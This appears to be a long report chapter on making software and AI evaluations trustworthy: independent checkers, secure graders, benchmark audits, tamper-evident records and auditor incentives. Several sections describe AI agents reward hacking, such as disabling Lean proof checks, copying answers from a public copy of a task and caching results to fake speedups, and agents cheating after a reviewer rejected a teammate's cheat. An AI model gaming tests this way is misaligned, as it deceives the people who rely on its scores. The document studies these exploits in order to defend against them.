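Sion and April found that a fresh conversation with the same model improved the tests, while switching to another provider's model did not. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, which suggests using a checker from another company, but the two findings measure different things.

A checker from another company may differ from the implementer in both its blind spots and its general ability. Sion and April acknowledge that they couldn't separate these two effects because they compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5's different blind spots may have helped, but its weaker ability to write this kind of test may have hurt more.

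By the formula, a weaker checker can leave fewer errors than a more able one if its misses are less related to the implementer's errors. In the earlier example, the implementer was wrong on 5% of inputs and an equally able checker shared half of those errors, leaving 2.5%. A checker whose misses were unrelated to the implementer's errors could miss 40% of them and leave only 2%. If it missed 60%, it would leave 3%, and the first checker would be the better choice. Diversity can make up for a lot of weakness, but only if the checker's errors actually differ from the implementer's. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues give reason to doubt that choosing a checker from a different company adds much diversity.

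The experiment also gave diversity little chance to help. The implementer's programs were all correct, and the planted faults came from Sion and April and two other models, so the implementer had made no misreadings for an outsider to catch. The published comparison implies that GPT-5.5 never caught the one equipment-loan fault that the implementer and the Sonnet test writers all missed. This hints at a blind spot shared across providers, but it is a single fault and may just have been very hard to find.

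A better experiment would have two or more models check their own and each other's implementations, on tasks where they make real mistakes. Xiang and colleagues' review experiment did this. The outside reviewer fixed slightly more of Codex's failures than Codex did, but no more of Claude's than Claude did. This is at most weak evidence that diversity helps.

The evidence so far is strongest for separating information. Huang and colleagues and Charoosaei and colleagues showed directly that models write worse tests when they can see faulty code. Experiments also support starting a fresh conversation, although part of the gain may come from the extra effort that Sion and April's test writers put in. I think a different model is a reasonable addition when it is about as able as the implementer, but I would not count its approval as independent.

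People can make the same mistakes as other people, as Knight and Leveson's students did. People and language models may well find different things hard, which would make it valuable to pair a person with a model. The human experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study did judge the seriousness of problems better than the AI reviewers. But none of these studies measured how often a person and a model miss the same fault in a program.

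### When every checker reads the same specification

If each checker had some chance of catching any given fault, a company could reduce the number of missed faults by adding more checkers. In the earlier example, a third checker would cut the share of faults that every checker misses from 2.5% to 1.25%, and a fourth would cut it to 0.63%. This is a much slower decline than in the naive calculation, but the extra checkers would still help, provided that a single objection is enough to stop the release.

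Taking a majority vote can make checkers more likely to miss a fault. If 60% of checkers would miss a subtle fault, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens whenever more than half of the population of checkers would fail on an input, because a larger panel is more likely to reflect the mistaken majority.

When a specification leaves something out, everyone who relies on it can have a nearly 100% chance of missing the omission. For example, the payments service's specification might assume that a retry keeps its order number, while the phone app issues a new one. A hundred reviewers who compare the code with that specification would all approve the code, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that it is correct.

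Krentsel and colleagues argue that if reviewers all use the same requirements, assumptions about the world and test procedure, more review examines the program more thoroughly but adds no evidence that the requirements or assumptions are right. Different models and tools may find more ordinary bugs. A reviewer with good general knowledge might also question the order numbers unprompted, so reviewers won't necessarily miss an omission. But the company can't rely on that, and the reviewer would still have to find out how the phone app behaves.

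Separate specifications might help if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which two teams independently wrote formal specifications and compared them before any coding, which exposed faults in the specifications. In another project, the programmers worked from three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only", since anything the writer had forgotten would be missing from all three.

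In exceptional cases, nothing important is left out. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its required behaviour fits on one line, and a proof can cover every possible input. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, so the circuit could still be too slow or overheat.

For anything more open-ended, the missing evidence has to come from the people who want the system or from observing the system in use. Krentsel and colleagues recommend showing people prototypes and borderline cases, asking reviewers to look for programs that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose, and releasing the system to a small group first while monitoring what happens. Monitoring can repeat the original mistake if it is based on the same documents. A monitor that looked for two charges with the same order number would miss the payments service's duplicate charges,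 because each retry has a new order number. To catch them, the company would have to compare the charges with what customers bought.

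## Who holds the tests, the grader and the records

Keeping test writers and reviewers separate from the implementer achieves little if the implementer can read the hidden tests, influence the grading program, or edit the log. An agent that can write to the payments service's results file could fail every retry test and still record a perfect score.

Between the submitted work and the published score there are several points where someone has control:

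| Point | In the payments service | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50 hidden tests of retries | The agent reads them, or a model saw them in training |
| Running environment | The machine on which the tests run | Files left behind by the agent change how the tests behave |
| Grading program | The software that decides whether each test passed | A crash counts as a pass |
| Record | The log of versions and results | Someone deletes a failed run |
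| Report | "The service passed 50 of 50 tests" | The company ran the tests ten times and published the best result |

An agent is the main threat to the environment and the grading program because its code runs there. The company behind the agent has more influence over the record and the report, and it can mislead the public without changing any tests.

### Following a score from start to finish

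The usual protection is to run the grader in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where this did not help and the agent got full marks.

In one task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Its submission included a setting that turned off part of the checking, and the isolated grader rebuilt the submission with that setting in place. In the other, the agent had to match records in a telecom dataset that belonged to the same customer. It found the answers in a public copy of the task and put them into the required format. The grader received a correct answer but no record of where it came from.

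BenchShield is software that follows a run through setup, the agent's work, the handover of the submission, grading, collection of the score and release of the results. It checks six conditions about who can reach what:

- The agent cannot see protected material, such as the answers.
- The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader.
- Only files that the task declares as part of the submission reach the grader.
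- The score comes from the grader and from nowhere else.
- A crash, a timeout or a skipped test never counts as a pass.
- Feedback, logs and leftovers from one run do not leak protected information or affect the next run.

A seventh condition is that an accepted result shows what the benchmark was designed to measure. Permissions and file records can't establish this, so BenchShield uses several AI auditors, each of which sees only the evidence for its own part of the question. The auditors can flag a run but can't change the recorded events.

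Before a run, BenchShield searches the task's files for routes by which an agent could influence its score. During the run, it records which routes the agent uses. It then gives one of four verdicts: the run passed the checks, a route was open but there is no evidence the agent used it, the agent used or tried a forbidden route, or the evidence is inconclusive. Distinguishing open routes from used ones protects honest agents. On the customer records task, one agent copied the answers, and another got the same score by building a genuine solution.

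Zheng and colleagues had three annotators review each of 456 agent runs, drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. They found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%), but the collection includes exploits that people provoked on purpose, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat. The median first attempt at hacking came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Inspecting only the starting environment or the final answer would miss much of this behavior.

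In a test on 144 runs, some honest and some replaying known exploits, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of those (96%). None of the 60 exploit runs passed the checks, though 8 were inconclusive and 2 were classed as having an open route that nobody had used. Of the 50 honest runs on tasks with an open route, BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 as exploits. A new kind of exploit might be harder to catch than these replays. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time. That is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so the figure may partly reflect how the comparison was set up.

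Isolation was still useful. Moving the grader to a separate environment blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of the tasks that broke one of the first four conditions. Blocking network access did so in only about 2%, because most of the exploits were local. No form of isolation helped when a grader treated crashes as passes or accepted results that didn't show what they were supposed to show.

### Treating the submission as hostile

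Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, designed their graders on the assumption that any submitted code might be an attack. Their benchmark has 69 programming tasks, and each is a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent keeps extending its own code. In one task it builds a program that runs the Lua 5.1 language, and then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. The grading of each step works like this:

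1. The grader copies the agent's files into a separate container and rebuilds the program from its source code, ignoring any finished program the agent left there.
2. It runs the program from an account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the score.
3. It uses its own test cases, most of them hidden. Where an official test suite is public, the upgrade tasks also include altered versions of its tests. The Ethereum tests, for instance, have different account balances, so an agent that memorised the published answers would get them wrong.
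4. It stops any process the agent started before it computes the score. If the build fails, the grading runs out of time, or fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero.

The last rule stops an agent from passing by preventing the tests from running. But it also means a defect in the grader can fail a correct program. Sion and April's harness had such a defect, which made it crash on valid tests.

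Some tasks require the agent to make code faster, and for these the grader measures correctness and speed on different inputs. Zeng and colleagues had attacked their own early graders. One of their test submissions stored earlier answers and appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, while the legitimate reference solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. But the same people designed the defences and chose the attacks, so they could have overlooked the same weakness both times. Attacks by an outside team would be a better test.

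The best of the nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were never completed by any model.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the grades with a sample of 2,157 of the agents' final reports. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. A clean report lowered the chance of failure from 43% to 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 86% to 82% for Grok 4.7. One failed check is enough to fail a step, so some of the failed programs may have been nearly right.

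Access can also depend on time. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent test its work on a practice set repeatedly, within fixed limits on time and language model use. The key to the final test set enters the agent's environment only after the agent stops working, so the agent can't tune its program to the final results. A separate AI auditor then checks the code and logs for cheating. Lu and colleagues tested this auditor on eight runs in which the agent lacked a credential it needed. The agent broke the rules in seven of them, and the auditor agreed with a human on all eight, though that is a small sample.

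### When a developer owns the questions

All these designs protect a benchmark from the agent, but not from whoever operates the benchmark. They don't help if a company whose models are being tested also owns the questions.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding, and most people had assumed the questions and answers would stay private.

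Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of this. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, but its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch accepted that it should have communicated this better.

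According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the benchmark's problems. Outsiders can't easily verify such a promise. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose which model version to release. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI did either.

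Withholding some solutions from a developer lets an evaluator check for an unfair advantage, since a model that had learned the answers should do worse on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers and to 28 of the 48 in the hardest, Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier problems that OpenAI had solutions for and 42% of the withheld ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had solutions for and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, solving 10 of the 20, compared with 5 of the other 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* called this "no evidence of over-fitting".

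This is reassuring, but the sets are small. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which could hide an advantage. Comparing the two sets using other companies' models would help rule that out. The results also concern later models, so they can't settle whether o3's score was fair.

### Choosing which score to publish

A company without access to the test questions can still get a flattering score by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that an undisclosed policy let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

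Choosing the best score from several versions inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest score will be about 31 points too high on average. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered identical or nearly identical models in the real Arena and again gained from choosing the best. Even if every vote is genuine, the published score can mislead readers who don't know how many versions the company tried.

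The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize calls the software that connects the model to the game a "harness". Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

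ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had a stake in which harness people used. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated what its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, then gave the 99.9% figure. There is a reasonable case for testing a model with the features its customers will use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and treats the Standard harness scores as the fair comparison between companies.

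Some press coverage left out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% overstates it by 37 points.

### Auditing the tests themselves

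Secure tests can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing tasks used in several of the experiments above, was an attempt to repair an earlier benchmark. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the ones that seemed fair.

OpenAI audited the set again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details the task never specified, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function a different name would fail.

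The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and false oracles cause failures, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and this audit didn't cover the other 362. Choosing tasks this way also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce from memory parts of some tasks and solutions, which come from public code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out, and it identified roughly which release had introduced the setting. Withholding the tests during a run doesn't help if the model saw the solution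 in training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had not created. It retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

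The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some tests were too lenient, and models may have guessed or remembered what other tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and noted that the maintainers had not replied to a report of the problem.

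Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in FrontierMath had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected set came out in June. Epoch AI had changed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 7% and 42% figures may not count exactly the same kinds of error, but the original estimate was clearly far too low, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems.

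Each of these organisations had a stake in what it audited. OpenAI examined benchmarks that rank its own models, and its finding that tests reject correct answers makes its models' failures look less serious. But it was also criticising a set it had curated, and its evidence of memorisation makes its models' successes less impressive. Epoch audited its own product, which OpenAI had funded, and published an embarrassing result. That is some reason to believe Epoch, but an outside auditor might have found the errors before companies had quoted the scores for a year and a half.

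### Records that let someone else repeat the check

Suppose the payments company announces that its release passed all 50 hidden tests. Another party who wanted to redo the check would need:

- the exact versions of the program, specification, tests and grader
- the environment, including every outside package and its version
- the raw result of each test, as well as the total
- a list of all runs, including those that failed or that someone stopped early
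- a history of who could change each of these items, and who did

For an AI model, the record must also include the model version, its settings, the test harness and the limits on time and cost. Running the model again may still give a different answer, because its output varies. But if the company saved the original output, an outsider can grade it again.

BenchShield seals a bundle of evidence for each run, including the agent's actions, the files that reached the grader and the source of the score. Its verdict on the first six conditions depends only on this bundle, so anyone with the bundle and the software should get the same result. They can also apply improved versions of the software to old runs. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary benchmark records almost never showed whether an attempted exploit had affected the score.

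Mathematics can provide unusually strong records. For some of the open problems in one of its newer benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes the transcript of the model's attempt and a proof in Lean. Readers can check the proof on their own computers without trusting Epoch's grader, though they should use their own settings, given what the agent in the Lean task did.

Publishing everything would ruin a hidden test set. As a compromise, the benchmark's owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the tests before anyone takes them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about well-chosen tests, but an auditor who later sees the tests can check them against it to confirm that nobody has altered them since.

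Hashes can also make a log tamper-evident, which means that changes to it leave a trace. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the system stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

with each entry. Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If someone changes the 12th of 100 test results from "fail" to "pass", the 12th hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

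Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes from the 12th onwards. To prevent this, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a public website. Even then, the log shows only that nobody changed an entry after the hash was sent. It would still look intact if the grader recorded a failed test as a pass, or if a run was never entered. Requiring the company to register each run before it starts would make missing results visible, as long as the company can't run the tests anywhere else.

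The auditor also needs to know whether customers are using the same program that passed the tests. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code, tools and packages went into a program, and which system built it. Accurate provenance could have exposed the hidden component in the XZ Utils packages, but only if somebody had checked it. Jia Tan, who prepared the packages, could also have signed a false statement.

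The signature should therefore come from a build service whose key the developer does not hold. If the developer's own company runs that service, its administrators could still sign a false statement. An outsider can check for this by building the program again from the same source and comparing the two copies. This works only if the build produces identical files each time, and many builds don't, sometimes because they insert the current date.

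## How auditors are chosen, paid and checked, and how much they must sample

Even with complete and unaltered records, an auditor usually can't check all of them. The payments service might handle ten million payments a year, and comparing one payment with what the customer bought could take several minutes. The auditor therefore checks a sample, and someone has to decide how large it should be and who picks it.

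### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share $q$ of the payments are double charges and the auditor picks $n$ payments at random. Each payment has a chance of $1-q$ of being correct, so all of them are correct with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of finding at least one double charge is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs $(1-q)^n$ to be no more than 0.05, which means

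$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Share of items that are defective | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed is close to $3/q$, so a defect ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks. The total number of payments hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks work about as well for ten million payments as for a hundred thousand. A small collection needs fewer checks. If 5 records out of 500 are wrong, 225 checks are enough.

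These figures assume the auditor recognises every defect it looks at. If it recognises only a fraction $d$ of them, $qd$ replaces $q$, so an auditor that overlooks half of the double charges needs 598 checks instead of 299. If the auditor shares the implementer's misreading and treats a retry after a new login as a new purchase, $d$ is zero for those charges, and the auditor will miss them however many it checks.

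One double charge disproves the claim that the service never charges twice, but a clean sample doesn't prove it. If 299 random payments are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all payments are double charges, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. The rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 50,000 double charges in ten million payments, and a sample of 299 would include none of them about 22% of the time.

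The formula also works only if every payment is equally likely to be selected. A company that picks the payments itself can leave out the bad ones. Even an honest shortcut, such as taking the first 299 payments on a Monday morning, would miss double charges that happen when the network is busy in the evening. An auditor who suspects that retried payments are charged twice can sample those separately. If the service double-charges half of all retries, checking five at random gives a 97% chance of finding a case, but the auditor learns nothing about other payments from them.

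Advance notice can spoil a random sample. If the company knows that the auditor will look at March, it can refund any double charges from that month beforehand. The company can announce that audits happen, but it shouldn't know which records the auditor will pick. It also has to hand over the full list of payments, or at least its hash, before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise it could delete entries. A payment that never reached the list can't turn up in the sample, so a careful auditor also picks some payments from the bank's statements and checks that they appear in the company's records.

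### When the risk of an audit deters misreporting

An audit can improve reports that nobody checks, if the people who write them fear being caught. Let $p$ be the chance of an audit, $d$ the chance that the audit detects a false report, $F$ the penalty, and $G$ the gain from misreporting. For a company that weighs only expected costs and gains, misreporting doesn't pay if

$$p \times d \times F > G.$$

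Suppose the payments company would gain $60,000 by hiding its double charges. If auditors examine one report in five and detect three-quarters of the false ones they examine, the penalty has to exceed $60,000/(0.2 × 0.75), or $400,000, to deter it. If they examine only one report in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. Raising the penalty is cheaper than auditing more often, but a company can't pay more than it has, and a regulator may be reluctant to impose a penalty that would close a business.

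The sampling formula works for any output, whoever or whatever produced it. Deterrence works only if the auditee knows about the penalty, wants to avoid it and can change its behaviour. A company's managers meet these conditions, but an AI agent probably doesn't. An agent doesn't pay fines, and in Vaid's experiments about a third of the agents that saw that a reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat cheated anyway. Anyone auditing an agent's work should therefore choose a sample large enough to find the defects, and direct any penalties at the company that runs the agent.

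### Changing the incentives of pollution auditors

A penalty for the auditee has little effect if the auditor covers up the violation. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes them more honest. They ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

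The scheme already had several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

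The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeat visits are back-checks.
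- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which readings the colleges would repeat. If the selections were independent, an auditor who filed ten false readings had only an 11% chance that none would be checked. A single mismatch is weak evidence of a false reading, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. The researchers therefore measured accuracy by taking the difference between the two readings for each pollutant, dividing it by that pollutant's standard deviation, and averaging the results. Honest errors will be too high about as often as too low, but an auditor who protects clients will report readings that are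 too low on average.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors didn't expect these visits, and the results didn't affect their pay. For particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, and the back-checks found 19% there. An auditor can report a reading just under the limit without measuring anything, and it probably attracts less attention than a very clean one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

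The new system lowered false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But its auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system than at the plants that paid them directly, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. In Gujarat, at least, the auditors could report much more accurately when it paid to do so, although some researchers had argued that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

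### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed a lot to the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

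The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's penalties probably explain why. Its harshest responses were to threaten closure or cut off a plant's electricity. It used these in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audit reports made a plant slightly over the limit more likely to be caught, but the expected penalty was still lower than the cost of cleaning up.

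Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that some of the changes would probably fail alone. A higher fee without back-checks gives an auditor more money to pocket or to kick back to the client. Back-checks without random assignment let plants hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

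Two comparisons hint at the effects of back-checks and of paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system also reported more accurately at their other plants under that system. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the differences.

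Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that two years may have been too short for the back-checkers to start colluding with the auditors.

It's unclear how well this would carry over to software. Test results should be easier to back-check than smoke, because a second auditor can run the same version of the program or grade the same saved output. But many audit findings are judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying auditors to match a back-check could then reward them for guessing what the other auditor will write.

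### Who should pay the auditor

In most markets, the auditee chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. An auditor who reports a problem risks losing the contract, while one known for leniency may attract more clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that in the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, a company it also audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

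The American reforms that followed still let companies hire their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and put auditors of public companies under the supervision of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of when they published their study in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

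Credit ratings offer a rough comparison between two sources of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. An assessor could then criticise one company without losing its income. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each at the spending levels they used. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would help start it.

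The assessor's income would still come from the industry. If contributions are voluntary, the companies could together threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but companies could still push for lenient rules about who qualifies as an assessor as long as they have a say in those rules. Koivula and Tlaie want the industry to contribute to the rules, along with universities and non-profits.

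Auditors paid by the government don't need the industry's money, but they rely on public budgets, which can fall short, as NASA's central fund for independent verification did. Governments may also lack expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments having the skills and speed to keep up with AI companies. Politicians may also want a favourable report, for instance when a government department is about to buy the system.

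Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association grew into the first TÜV, a type of inspection organisation that now tests products from cars to medical devices. An insurer could offer lower premiums to AI companies that pass a credible audit.

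But boilers explode one at a time, and often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many places at once, and insurers have little past experience to base prices on. An insurer also cares only about harm that its policy covers. If the law doesn't hold the AI company liable for harm to others, neither the company nor its insurer has to pay. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance will work only alongside strong liability laws.

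Assignment by a third party, as in Gujarat, prevents a company from shopping for an auditor, but the assigned auditor may know nothing about the company. Learning a large company's accounts takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields should last longer than a year. Longer assignments, however, give the auditor more time to form ties with the company. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. If only three exist and two are lenient, the draw will usually pick a lenient one.

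Forced rotation limits how long those ties can last, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports. As long as plants choose the next auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

None of these arrangements deals with every financial tie. An assessor who used to work at an AI company may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to offend it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships, that companies and auditors use standard contracts, and that people wait for a period before moving between the two. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors.

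### A hiring law that let employers decide whether it applied

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that requiring an outside audit achieves little if employers can decide for themselves whether they need one. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell job applicants that it uses the tool.

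The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for evidence of compliance at 391 employers, about four months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and job listings as an applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

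The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how the employer describes its own hiring process, which outsiders can't see. The study calls a missing audit report "null compliance" because it could mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or considers itself exempt.

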